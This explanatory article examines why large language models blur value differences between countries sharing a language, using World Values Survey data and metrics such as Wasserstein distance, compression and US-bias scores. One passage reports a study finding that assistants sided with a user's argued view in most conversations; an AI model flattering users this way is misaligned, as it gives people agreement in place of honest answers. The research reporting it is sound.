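# Why large language models miss value differences between countries that share a major language

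## Shared languages, national values and how language models learn

The World Values Survey is a repeated international survey of about 1,000 or more adults in each country, covering religion, family, work, politics and morals. It asks how important religion is in the respondent's life, with four possible answers from "very important" to "not at all important". In the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, 87% of respondents in Kenya and 33% in the United States chose "very important". These percentages are based on counts in the International Household Survey Network's *World Values Survey* (2023) for Kenya and *World Values Survey* (2024) for the United States. Separate polls reported in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Religion's Importance Varies Around the World* put the share in the United Kingdom at 10% or lower.

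English is an official language in Kenya and the main language of the other two countries. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent English for readers in all three. But on questions of this kind, they often give everyone who writes in English one country's answer or a blend of different countries' answers. A within-language gap is a model's failure to reproduce measured differences between countries that share a language. Such gaps also occur in Spanish, Arabic, French and Portuguese.

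All five are high-resource languages, meaning that a large amount of digital text in them is available for training. The label applies to each language as a whole and doesn't indicate how much of the text comes from Kenya, Colombia or Jordan. The five are also pluricentric, which means that each has several national standards, as Spanish does in Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

### Vocabulary, facts and values

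A model can be wrong about a country's vocabulary, its facts and practices, or its values. In Spanish, a car is usually a *coche* in Spain, a *carro* in Colombia and an *auto* in Argentina, and using the wrong word for the country is a vocabulary error. The school year starts around March in Argentina and in September in Spain, so a model that plans an Argentine child's first day of school for September makes a factual error. Whether obedience is among the most important things to teach that child is a question of values. People in the same country answer it differently, so a survey can estimate the distribution of answers, but no single answer is correct for the whole country.

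A model can make one of these errors without the other. For example, it can use flawless Argentine verb forms while giving a Mexican view of religion. In *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) similarly separated linguistic form from common ground (the knowledge that members of a culture take for granted), "aboutness" (the topics people care to discuss) and values. They called it unjustified to assume that English carries a single set of worldviews, and noted that the Nordic countries share a fairly homogeneous culture across several languages.

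Most of their evidence on variation within a language concerns linguistic form. Spanish grammar differs considerably between Spain and Argentina, but a widely used Spanish model did not distinguish between the two. A model built for Algerian Arabic classified the sentiment of Algerian texts better than a general Arabic model did. Such results give reason to expect that models will have trouble with values too, but they don't demonstrate it, because dialect shows in nearly every sentence, while an opinion about obedience may never be written down.

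### How the survey samples and asks

The WVS began in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. Its preferred design is a random (full probability) sample of adults, interviewed face to face at home. In Egypt, according to IHSN, interviewers completed 1,200 such interviews in Arabic in just over two weeks in the summer of 2018. Samples elsewhere are similar in size or larger, with 1,003 people in Argentina and 1,520 in Colombia, both according to IHSN, and 3,056 in the United Kingdom. With 1,000 respondents, the usual margin of error on a percentage is about three points either way, and somewhat more where interviewers work through clusters of neighbouring households. Differences of ten points or more between two countries are therefore unlikely to be due to sampling error.

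Every national team in the World Values Survey starts from the same English questionnaire. According to the survey's documentation, each team must translate it into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. Under the master questionnaire, interviewers do not read out "don't know" and record it only when the respondent offers it.

Comparisons between a model and the survey need to distinguish a country's whole population from its speakers of one language, since many Kenyans and Nigerians use English as a second language. The survey records the language of each interview. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared four models with the survey, counting only people in each country who had answered in the language under test. They also weighted the answers to correct for groups that a sample over- or under-represents.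 The IHSN figures for Kenya and the United States are unweighted counts.

Interview methods also vary. The American team interviewed people online and by telephone, and people may describe themselves as more religious to a visiting interviewer than on a web form. Pew's figure for the United States is 42%, nine points above the WVS figure, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of survey and year can affect the result. The gap between Kenya and the United States is 54 points, so method probably doesn't explain most of it.

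The fieldwork also had irregularities. One question lists eleven qualities that children can learn at home and lets respondents choose up to five. Tunisian respondents chose eight on average, so interviewers there seem not to have enforced the limit, and Tunisia's high percentages on that question are hardly comparable with its neighbours'. Some teams left out questions. The Egyptian file has no answers on whether people would object to an unmarried couple next door, which the Jordanian and Moroccan teams did ask.

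All these figures come from particular years, and newer ones are on the way. The WVS planned its eighth wave for 2024 to 2026. In *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, the Policy Institute at King's announced a £1 million grant for the British part, with fieldwork in 2026.

### What people in these countries answered

The question on children's qualities is useful because respondents can name only five, so choosing obedience leaves room for four others. The table gives the percentage of respondents who named each quality. Jordan's figures come from the Wave 7 data, and the rest come from King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023), which compares 24 countries.

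| Language | Country | Religious faith | Obedience | Independence | Determination | Good manners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Egypt | 82 | 56 | 14 | 11 | 96 |
| Arabic | Jordan | 77 | 47 | 28 | 19 | 86 |
| Arabic | Morocco | 67 | 36 | 43 | 31 | 88 |
| English | Nigeria | 73 | 58 | 31 | 21 | 89 |
| English | United States | 32 | 21 | 56 | 39 | 52 |
| English | Australia | 13 | 19 | 52 | 43 | 84 |
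| English | United Kingdom | 9 | 12 | 53 | 41 | 85 |
| Spanish | Mexico | 32 | 57 | 33 | 24 | 86 |
| Spanish | Spain | 15 | 41 | 47 | 38 | 83 |

Morocco and Egypt share Arabic, but Moroccans named independence three times as often as Egyptians did. Mexico, Egypt and Nigeria are within two points of one another on obedience, even though their major languages differ. The United Kingdom, which shares English with Nigeria, is 46 points below it.

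No single ranking of the countries from "more traditional" to "less traditional" fits every column of the table. The United States is between Nigeria and the United Kingdom on religious faith, but on good manners it comes last of all 24 countries, and the United Kingdom is almost level with Nigeria. Hard work, which the table leaves out, divides the English-speaking countries differently, with 74% naming it in Nigeria and 68% in the United States, compared with 48% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Australia. The order of the Arabic-speaking countries also changes between questions. Egypt is the most conservative of the three on obedience, but when the survey asked which groups people would not want as neighbours, 88% of Jordanians named people with AIDS, compared with 57% of Egyptians and 43% of Moroccans. A model that had learned only that one country is "more conservative" than another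 would get many of these items wrong.

Latin American countries differ most clearly on religion. Religion Unplugged's *Examining The Countries That Are The Most (And Least) Religious* (2023) reports, using WVS data, that about half of Mexicans call religion very important. In that comparison, only Nicaragua and Puerto Rico reach 60%. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay are much less religious. In Uruguay, a third of respondents said religion is not at all important to them, and another third said it is not very important. Among the qualities respondents named, Mexico and Spain differ most on unselfishness, which 39% of Mexicans and 5% of Spaniards named.

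On other items, countries that share a language do agree. In Egypt, 97% of respondents say religion is very important, compared with 95% in Jordan and 89% in Morocco. None of the 1,200 Egyptian respondents chose either of the two lower answers. At least 98% in Egypt and Jordan say family is very important, as do 89% in Morocco. Mexicans and Spaniards value good manners about equally. In the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, between 49% and 56% named independence, and between 71% and 80% named tolerance. Giving one answer per language would do little harm on items like these, and a test made up mostly of them would find almost no gap.

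Even the richer English-speaking countries differ in how important people consider religion. Our World in Data's *Religion has become less important in some English-speaking countries* covers five of them from 1993 to 2022. The share of people who considered religion important started at 79% in the United States and 38% in New Zealand, and fell in both.

Some of the differences are recent. In 1990, 89% of people in Great Britain and 76% in the United States thought good manners especially important for children. By the latest survey wave, the figures were 85% and 52%, so the gap had grown from 13 points to 33. British support for teaching obedience fell from 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022. Text from the 1990s is still online, and a model trained on it absorbs opinions that have since lost support.

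Countries also differ in how far their people agree with one another. American answers on religion split into 33%, 24%, 23% and 20% across the four options, while 87% of Kenyan answers were for one option. A single reply can represent most Kenyans but not most Americans, which is one reason researchers compare whole distributions of answers as well as the most common answer.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

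Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel combined about ten of the survey's questions into two scales and plotted each country at its respondents' average. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and is based on questions about the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, abortion and the qualities wanted in children. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People near the survival end put economic and physical security first and tend to be less trusting of strangers and less accepting of homosexuality.

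The reasoning behind the second axis does not involve language. As Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy's long-term, but fragile appeal* summarises it, people everywhere desire free choice, but those who grew up unsure of survival put security first. If that is right, countries that share a language but have very different histories of prosperity should be far apart on the map, and many are. Inglehart and Welzel put the United States, Great Britain, Australia and a few others in an "English-speaking" zone, but Nigeria in the African–Islamic zone. Mexico and Argentina are in the Latin American zone, and Spain is in Catholic Europe.

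The table above contains the data for one component of the vertical axis, which is the sum of the percentages for religious faith and obedience minus those for independence and determination. Egypt scores +113, Nigeria +79, Jordan +77, Mexico +32, Morocco +29, Spain −29, the United States −42, Australia −63 and the United Kingdom −73. On this measure, Morocco is 3 points from Mexico and 84 points from Egypt.

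Two averages per country leave out a great deal. The calculation excludes good manners, so the widest difference between Britons and Americans in the table doesn't affect where this component places them. A model could be close to a country on the map and still get many of its people's answers wrong.

### How a language model acquires its answers

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text, mostly from the web, as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. No term in that sum refers to a country, so training treats a column from a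 Mexican newspaper and one from a Spanish newspaper in the same way, and the model learns the difference between them only to the extent that it helps to predict words. The result is a base model, which continues a text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes what the model has learned by this point as a statistical prior over human opinions, meaning that it assigns higher probability to some continuations of "the most important thing to teach a child is" than to others.

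The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and continue training the model on those pairs, usually with the same next-token objective and on far less text. The model learns to reply, follow a format and adopt the even tone of an assistant. Somebody wrote or selected each example answer, and the answer probably did not depend on a country unless the request mentioned one.

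In preference tuning, people or other models compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Liu and colleagues describe both of these later stages as shifting the prior towards the opinions in the preference data, whose annotators come from various countries and age groups. Suppose that raters in Egypt would prefer one reply to a question about obedience and raters in Morocco would prefer another. If the request does not say where the user lives, a ranking that pools their judgements can only favour one of the replies or settle on something in between.

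### The puzzle of abundant text

Large language models tend to give a Mexican and a Spaniard, or an Egyptian and a Moroccan, the same view of how to raise a child, even though they are trained on a great deal of Spanish and Arabic text that is full of clues to where it comes from. More text in a language makes a model more fluent in it, but quantity alone seems to be a poor guide to how well the model reflects the values of each country that speaks it. Liu and colleagues found that the answers of one model, DeepSeek-R1, matched survey opinion in Slovakia and Mongolia surprisingly well, while Egypt was among the worst-matched countries, although far more text exists in Arabic than in Slovak or Mongolian.

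One wrong answer can have several causes, which is part of the difficulty. A user in Madrid might ask in Spanish how much weight parents should give to obedience. The prompt may contain no country cue, which is anything that indicates the country, from its name to a regional word. Without a cue, the model gives the answers of its default country. If that is Mexico, the reply will be wrong for Madrid even if the model could describe Spain's values perfectly. Or the model may have learned nothing usable about how Spaniards and Mexicans differ, in which case naming Spain will not help. Or it may have learned that Mexicans favour obedience more, but put the difference at four points when the survey found 16. A single reply looks much the same in all three cases.

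## How a value gap inside one language is measured

To tell these failures apart, researchers need a model's estimates for several countries that share a language, and need to measure the differences between those countries as well as the error for each one. The average error is easier to compute, but it can be low even when the model has missed every difference.

### Distance from one country's answers

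The simplest measure compares averages. If s is a country's mean answer in the survey and m is the model's answer, the normalised score is

1 − |m − s| / (highest option − lowest option)

The score equals 1 for an exact match and 0 when the model and the country are at opposite ends of the scale. Dividing by the range makes a four-option question comparable with a ten-point one. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) rescaled answers to run from 0 to 1 for the same reason in *Randomness, Not Representation*.

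An average discards disagreement within a country. When the options are numbered 1 to 4, the American answers on religion (33%, 24%, 23% and 20%) average 2.30. A model that always picks option 2 is off by only 0.30 on a range of 3, so it scores 0.90, even though 76% of Americans picked a different option.

Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions. It is the smallest amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other, counting how many steps along the scale each share of answers has to move. For K ordered options,

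W = Σₖ |M(k) − S(k)| / (K − 1), with k running from 1 to K − 1

Here M(k) and S(k) are the shares of the model's and the survey's answers at option k or below. For the model that always picks option 2, 33% of the American answers are one step away on one side, 23% are one step away on the other, and 20% are two steps away. The average is 0.96 steps, which gives a distance of 0.32 when divided by 3. Wedgwood and colleagues used this measure for ordered options. For unordered options, they used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.

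Jensen–Shannon distance is another way to compare distributions. It measures how far the model's distribution P and the survey's distribution Q each are from their average, A = (P + Q) / 2:

JS = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/A) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/A))

Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country answers "very important", the first of four options. A model that always picks the second option and a model that always picks the fourth are both at a Jensen–Shannon distance of 1, while their Wasserstein distances are 0.33 and 1. Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice for questions about values with ordered options.

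Any distance between distributions penalises a single answer more where people disagree. No fixed reply can get closer to the American distribution than 0.32. In Kenya, where 87% chose "very important", that one reply is at most 0.13 away. Wedgwood and colleagues scored one model answer per question and condition, so part of every distance they report is a floor of this kind. Their main measure, directional alignment, is less exposed to it because it subtracts one distance from another:

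directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

H is the survey distribution, B is the model's answer to the plain English question, and R is its answer to the prompt under test. A positive value means that the prompt moved the model's answer closer to the country's survey distribution, but not that the model distinguishes the country from its neighbours. If the plain answer is more secular than the survey responses in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, one generic "Arab" answer could produce a positive value for all three.

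### Size and pattern of the differences

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) measures separately how large a model's estimated differences between countries are and whether the model assigns them to the right countries. The researchers asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party, and compared the estimates with ratings from survey respondents, most of them students.

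Compression describes the size. For one question asked in n countries,

compression = SD(m₁, …, mₙ) / SD(s₁, …, sₙ)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A value of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much as the survey's, and 0 means the model gives every country the same answer.

Pattern accuracy is the correlation across countries between the model's estimates and the survey means:

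r = Σ(m_c − m̄)(s_c − s̄) / √(Σ(m_c − m̄)² × Σ(s_c − s̄)²)

The bars mark averages over the countries. The correlation is +1 when the estimates rise linearly with the survey means and −1 when they fall linearly as the survey means rise. It ignores the size of the differences between countries, so a model can have perfect pattern accuracy even when the differences it estimates are tiny.

With only two countries, a correlation on a single question can only be +1 or −1, or undefined if the model gives both the same answer. A slope across many questions is more informative. Let D_q be the surveyed difference between the two countries on question q and d_q the model's estimate of it. The slope of the line that best predicts d from D is

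b = Σ(D_q − D̄)(d_q − d̄) / Σ(D_q − D̄)²

A slope of 1 means the estimated differences grow as fast as the surveyed ones, and a slope of 0 means the two are unrelated. A negative slope means the model tends to reverse the surveyed differences. A model that estimated each difference between Mexico and Spain at a quarter of its surveyed size would have a slope of 0.25.

When the slope is calculated across countries on one question, rather than across questions for one pair of countries, it equals pattern accuracy multiplied by compression. A low slope can therefore come from differences that are too small, in the wrong places, or both, so it helps to report pattern accuracy and compression as well.

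Sampling error makes models look somewhat worse than they are, because it adds spread to the survey means and weakens the correlation. Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents into two halves and kept only the variation that both halves shared. This raised compression from 0.43–0.49, depending on the model, to 0.47–0.54. They also estimated that a model that reproduced the true means exactly would correlate with the survey at about .90, so sampling error accounts for little of the shortfall. It matters more when countries' means are close together, because the same error is then a larger part of the difference.

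### A worked example

Suppose three countries share a language, and their people average 3, 5 and 7 on a survey question with a scale from 1 to 10. The table compares four imaginary models. The last column shows each model's difference between the countries that average 3 and 7, divided by the surveyed difference of 4.

| Model | Estimates | Mean normalised score | Compression | Pattern accuracy | Share of outer difference |
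|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 | 0.87 | 0.10 | +1 | 0.10 |
| B | 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| C | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 0.85 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| D | 5.0, 7.0, 9.0 | 0.78 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

Model A is off by 1.8 points for each of the outer countries, a fifth of the nine-point range, so it scores 0.80, 1.00 and 0.80. Model B is off by 2.2 points for each and scores 0.76, 1.00 and 0.76. Their averages differ by only 0.03, even though Model A puts the countries in the right order and Model B reverses it. Both models show a tenth of the real spread. Model C, which has no information about the countries, scores between the two.

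Model D reproduces every difference exactly but places all three countries two points too high, and it has the lowest score of the four. Someone choosing a model by its average score would reject the only one without a within-language gap. A model can have a good average score for each country and still have a complete gap, because an answer near the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer.

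Real results resemble those of models A and B. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, the four models' average errors were between 0.68 and 0.93 on a scale with a range of 5, giving normalised scores of 0.81 to 0.86. Within a society, the models' estimates for the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey at .83 to .87. Across societies, the average correlation for a scenario was only .23 to .33. The high within-society correlations mostly reflect knowledge that applies nearly everywhere, such as that laughing suits a party better than a funeral.

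*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found the same problem with a different questionnaire. The models' scores for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, and the paper concluded that distance from the human scores was not enough to evaluate a model. It proposed a ratio that also accounts for how far the model's answer for a country is from the global average.

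### Forced choices and free text

All these measures require a number from the model, and researchers usually get one by making it pick an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how informative such choices are using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies they found that gave language models this test, 10 had used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant of the ten models gave none about a quarter of the time. The models mostly replied that they had no personal opinions, and they often argued both sides.

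The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. Based on the majority stance across ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 reversed its multiple-choice answer on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. Small changes to the wording of the question, such as asking for a "view" instead of an "opinion", also shifted the results. Switching between the most different wordings moved each model further on the test's political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

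These problems are serious for anyone who wants to know a model's opinion, but it is less clear that they distort measured differences between countries. All the reversals went the same way, from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text. If a format pushes the answers for Mexico and Spain equally towards "agree", it changes the error for each country but not the difference between them. Röttger and colleagues didn't compare countries, so their results don't show whether the push is equal.

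Khan and colleagues found similar instability in five models from 2024 and early 2025. They took 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries and changed only the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts in a model's answers often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A change of format could therefore look like a cultural difference larger than many real ones.

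The response format can also create differences between countries. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of this kind using a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries, and the ranking disappeared. Subtracting one country's score from another's removes a push towards "agree" that is the same for both, but it does not remove format effects that differ between countries, as this one did.

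They also warn about the choice of questions. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on a few cultural dimensions and compared these groups with those based on all six. With very few dimensions, the match was close to chance in both the human data and the models' answers. Accurate estimates of religiosity in Colombia and Argentina are therefore weak evidence that a model's estimates of obedience there are also accurate.

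Khan and colleagues do not consider survey-based tests "fundamentally invalid", and others have defended such tests. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a fixed format, despite what it leaves out, gives a consistent basis for large comparisons. It also cites evidence that models' political leanings point in the same direction across questionnaires.

Eriksson and colleagues give a more direct answer for differences between countries. They repeated 30 of their scenarios with a blunter question and again with a scale from 0 to 100. Across the four models and three versions, compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 and pattern accuracy between 0.21 and 0.33. So the finding that models shrink differences between societies did not depend on one wording. But all three versions asked for a number, so the test does not address Röttger and colleagues' point about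 free text.

Refusals also become rare when the prompt asks for an estimate of what other people think. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, GPT-5 declined 0.24% of the time and the other three models never did, though all four are also much newer than the models that Röttger and colleagues tested. Unlike a model's "own" opinion about obedience, such an estimate can be checked against a survey. But it measures what a model can work out when someone asks about a country, which may be quite different from what it tells a parent who asks for advice.

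Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to that situation in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. A simulated user talks to an assistant in Brazilian Portuguese for five turns about one of 38 topics, either asking for its opinion or arguing for one side, and another model classifies the assistant's final reply. Across 13 assistants, the median rate of siding with the user's view was 50% when the user asked directly and 79% when the user argued. A questionnaire can't measure this behaviour because it has no user to agree with. However, no survey has put Brazilians and Portuguese through the same debate, so there is no national distribution to score the assistants' replies against.

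### The constants in Hofstede's questionnaire

Many studies use the Values Survey Module (VSM) instead of the World Values Survey. It grew out of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's analysis of surveys of employees at one international company. Its current version has 24 questions and six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (roughly, how far people accept unequal power). Each dimension combines the mean answers to four questions, here a, b, c and d:

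score = w₁(a − b) + w₂(c − d) + C

The researcher chooses the constant C, but the weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, point out that the constants behind the published country scores are unreported, so absolute scores can't be compared. If a model scores 30 points below Mexico when C is 0, setting C to 30 makes it match Mexico exactly.

A common way to rank models is to add up each model's distances from several countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) does this over all six dimensions and gets totals such as 710 for GPT-4 and 1,174 for GPT-5. Different constants would change those totals and could change the order of the models.

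The constants cancel when both scores in a comparison contain the same ones. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, made use of this with JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They had it answer as Saudi and as American respondents and subtracted one profile from the other. Treating the six differences as a vector d, and the published Saudi–American differences as a vector h, they computed

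share covered = (d · h) / |h|²  and  discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

In English, JEV covered 87% of the published difference along its direction, but the discrepancy was still 62%. This was mainly because the model rated Saudis 33 points lower than Americans on long-term orientation, while Hofstede's scores put them 10 points higher. The 87% share alone would not have shown this reversal. The overall direction of the national difference was the same in all eight ways of posing the questions, including one with the options in reverse order.

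Masoud and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, also avoid the constants, by comparing only the order of the countries on each dimension. Neither method corrects problems in the human scores. According to the VSM manual, scores are comparable only between samples that match in everything but nationality, and Asseri and Asseri's Saudi and American scores come from different respondents and years. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) note that the country data come from the original questionnaire, not its revisions. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) acknowledges criticism of the VSM's quality as a psychological test, but uses it because so much other research does.

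A more basic obstacle is that benchmark data may not separate countries that share a language. The published VSM data that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used combine the Arab countries into one entry. Masoud and colleagues also used a single Arab value, and they used the United States to represent English. A study that uses a single Arab value cannot detect a gap between Egypt and Morocco, whatever the model's answers.

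### Comparing countries within one language

Comparisons across languages include translation errors. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn noticed that the German version of a World Values Survey question about "having casual sex" asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. The Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal marital relationship. If Egyptians disapprove more than Germans do, some of the difference may come from the wording.

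Suppose that a country's survey mean on a question is the sum of the value its people hold (v), an effect of the translation (t) and sampling error (e). For two countries that used the same translation, subtracting gives

s₁ − s₂ = (v₁ + t + e₁) − (v₂ + t + e₂) = (v₁ − v₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

If a translation's wording shifts answers equally in both countries, the shift cancels out when the countries are compared. Even a flawed translation then does limited damage to the comparison, though the question may measure something other than what its author intended. This is reassuring for the Arabic VSM, since Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page posts other researchers' translations "without quality control".

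The same subtraction works for the model's answers. A prompt's language can shift them regardless of which country it names, and if each country gets its own language, those shifts look like differences between countries. Eriksson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, first in English and then in each country's own language. Counting only variation that appeared again on a second run, the spread of its estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.80 times the spread in the survey. But the slope of its estimates on the surveyed differences barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.41, so the larger differences between countries were no more accurate. Writing the prompts for Colombia and Argentina in the same Spanish avoids this false variation.

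In practice, the questionnaires often differ. According to the European Values Study's *Translation harmonization between shared-language countries*, each country in the survey's fifth wave produced its own version, even if it shared a language with another country. National teams could translate together and then adapt the agreed text, or adapt a translation that one country had already finished. Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016) advise keeping differences that reflect real institutions or usage, such as "boot" in Britain and "trunk" in the United States, and removing the rest. Unnecessary differences in how teams translate the answer options can affect the results.

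The same can happen in the World Values Survey, so researchers should compare the two countries' versions of a question before treating a gap of a few points as a difference in values. Harkness and colleagues caution that even when the wording is identical, people in different countries may understand it differently, and that little research shows how to prevent this. Still, this uncertainty is much smaller than that of comparing an Arabic question with a German one. In the survey that Eriksson and colleagues used, one pair of countries, Algeria and Saudi Arabia, answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models recovered the difference between them.

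## What a model assumes when it is told only the language

If a parent in Cairo and a parent in Casablanca type the same Arabic question about obedience, a language model receives the same input and gives both the same answer, apart from random variation. The model's compression for Egypt and Morocco is then 0 and its pattern accuracy is undefined, even if it has learned a great deal about both countries. Such a prompt can still reveal the model's default country, and whether people there speak the language at all.

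### Knowing and assuming

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities. For example, a model may be capable of giving Spain's emergency number, but its propensity determines which country it assumes when someone asks in Spanish for "the emergency number". Most tests of cultural knowledge name the country in the question, so they measure only capability.

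Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, give the example of a model that is asked in English when the school year starts. It answers September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia and India. They suspect that the model has memorised the dates for many countries but cannot tell which date applies. To test this, they wrote 1,700 English questions that name no country and paired each with two countries whose correct answers differ. They then supplied each country in turn and checked whether the model's preference moved to the right answer both times. A small model they had trained on English news without country labels passed on only 21% of the pairs. Some wrong answers must therefore come from missing or unusable knowledge, at least in small models.

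Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured how much difference naming the country makes. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, as an American would. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is the usual colour there. They call this the explicit–implicit localization gap:

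gap = P(local answer | "I live in X" + question in English) − P(local answer | question in X's language, no country named)

Each question offered two answers, such as two first names, one American and one from a country where the language is spoken. The researchers tested seven models in English, French, Turkish, Russian and Bengali. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. In Gemma 2, the gap was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version and 22 for the 27-billion version.

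The formula changes both the language and the information about the country, so a model that simply works better in English will also show a gap. But naming the country has a large effect. Gemma 2 9B gave the French answer to about 60% of the French questions when the language was the only hint, and to 90% when the prompt named France. With two options, guessing would give 50%. The figures for American answers to the English questions were almost identical. English alone evidently does not lead this model to answer as if the user were American. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English is too widely used to point to any one country.

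A single local word before the question, such as a dish, a currency or a city, is a much weaker cue than the country's name, but it still shrank the gap dramatically in every model and language. Real users often include such words without thinking about it. When several countries share a language, though, some of these words only narrow down which country the user is from. A question that mentions pesos is unlikely to come from Spain, but it could come from Mexico, Argentina or several other countries.

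When Veselovsky and colleagues had the models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, naming a country in the prompt also made the versions more alike and, according to an AI judge, more stereotyped. In these tests, French always stood for France, so the gap measures whether a model leaves its general default for a local answer, not whether it can tell France from Belgium or Haiti.

### Which country's facts a model gives

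LocQA, a test by Mor-Lan and colleagues, compares countries that share a language. It has 44 questions about facts that vary by country, such as the national emergency number, the legal drinking age and the start of the fiscal year. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language. The test has 2,156 answers for 49 locales. A locale is a country paired with one of its languages. Twenty locales are for Spanish, seven each for English and French, and two for Portuguese. The United States counts under both English and Spanish. The test doesn't cover Arabic, and the native-speaker rule excludes Nigeria, Kenya and India from the English list.

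The researchers put each question to 32 models without instructions or answer options. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged the replies, recording which countries' correct answers each one contained. Human annotators agreed with 92% of 80 sampled judgements, and repeating the evaluation with GPT-5-mini gave nearly the same results.

US bias compares how often the American answer appears with how often it would be right. For a language with C countries and a test of Q questions,

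B_US = (1/Q) Σ_q I(the reply to q includes the US answer) − (1/QC) Σ_q Σ_c I(country c's answer to q is the US answer)

I equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second term is needed because some countries share the same answer. For example, 911 is the emergency number in both Mexico and the United States, so a model that gives it to a Spanish speaker isn't necessarily defaulting to the United States. The researchers calculate B_US for each of the 11 languages other than English and average the results.

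Regional bias compares a country's share of the model's answers with its share of the correct answers in the data:

B_R(c) = (N_model(c) / Σ_k N_model(k)) / (N_data(c) / Σ_k N_data(k))

N_model(c) is the number of replies that include country c's correct answer. N_data(c) is the number of the language's countries that share c's answer, including c itself, summed over all questions. The model over-represents a country if the value is above 1 and under-represents it if the value is below 1.

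Suppose three countries share a language, and the emergency number is 112 in two of them and 911 in the third. N_data is 2, 2 and 1, so the expected shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. If a model replies "112", the observed shares are 50%, 50% and 0%, and the regional bias is 1.25 for the first two countries and 0 for the third. If it lists both numbers, each country has an observed share of a third, and the biases are 0.83, 0.83 and 1.67. The most complete reply therefore appears to favour the country with the unusual number. This happens because both formulas count a model as neutral if it picks one country at random for each question and gives only that country's answer.

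The American answer appeared in about 50% of replies to questions in languages other than English, compared with an expected 26%, giving an average US bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. These figures include the 17.5% of replies, on average, in which the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. For example, a reply in Korean about "my" international dialling code listed the codes of South Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, the model chose the American option where it was also valid in some of the language's countries. Only 6.5% replaced the local answer altogether, as when a model answered a French question about the signing of "the constitution" with the date of the American one.

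Models also favoured some countries within each language. In Spanish, they over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia, and in French they favoured France over Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali. Brazil also scored consistently high. The high score for the United States in Spanish may be partly due to long lists, which inflate the score of any country whose answers are unusual, as in the example with three countries.

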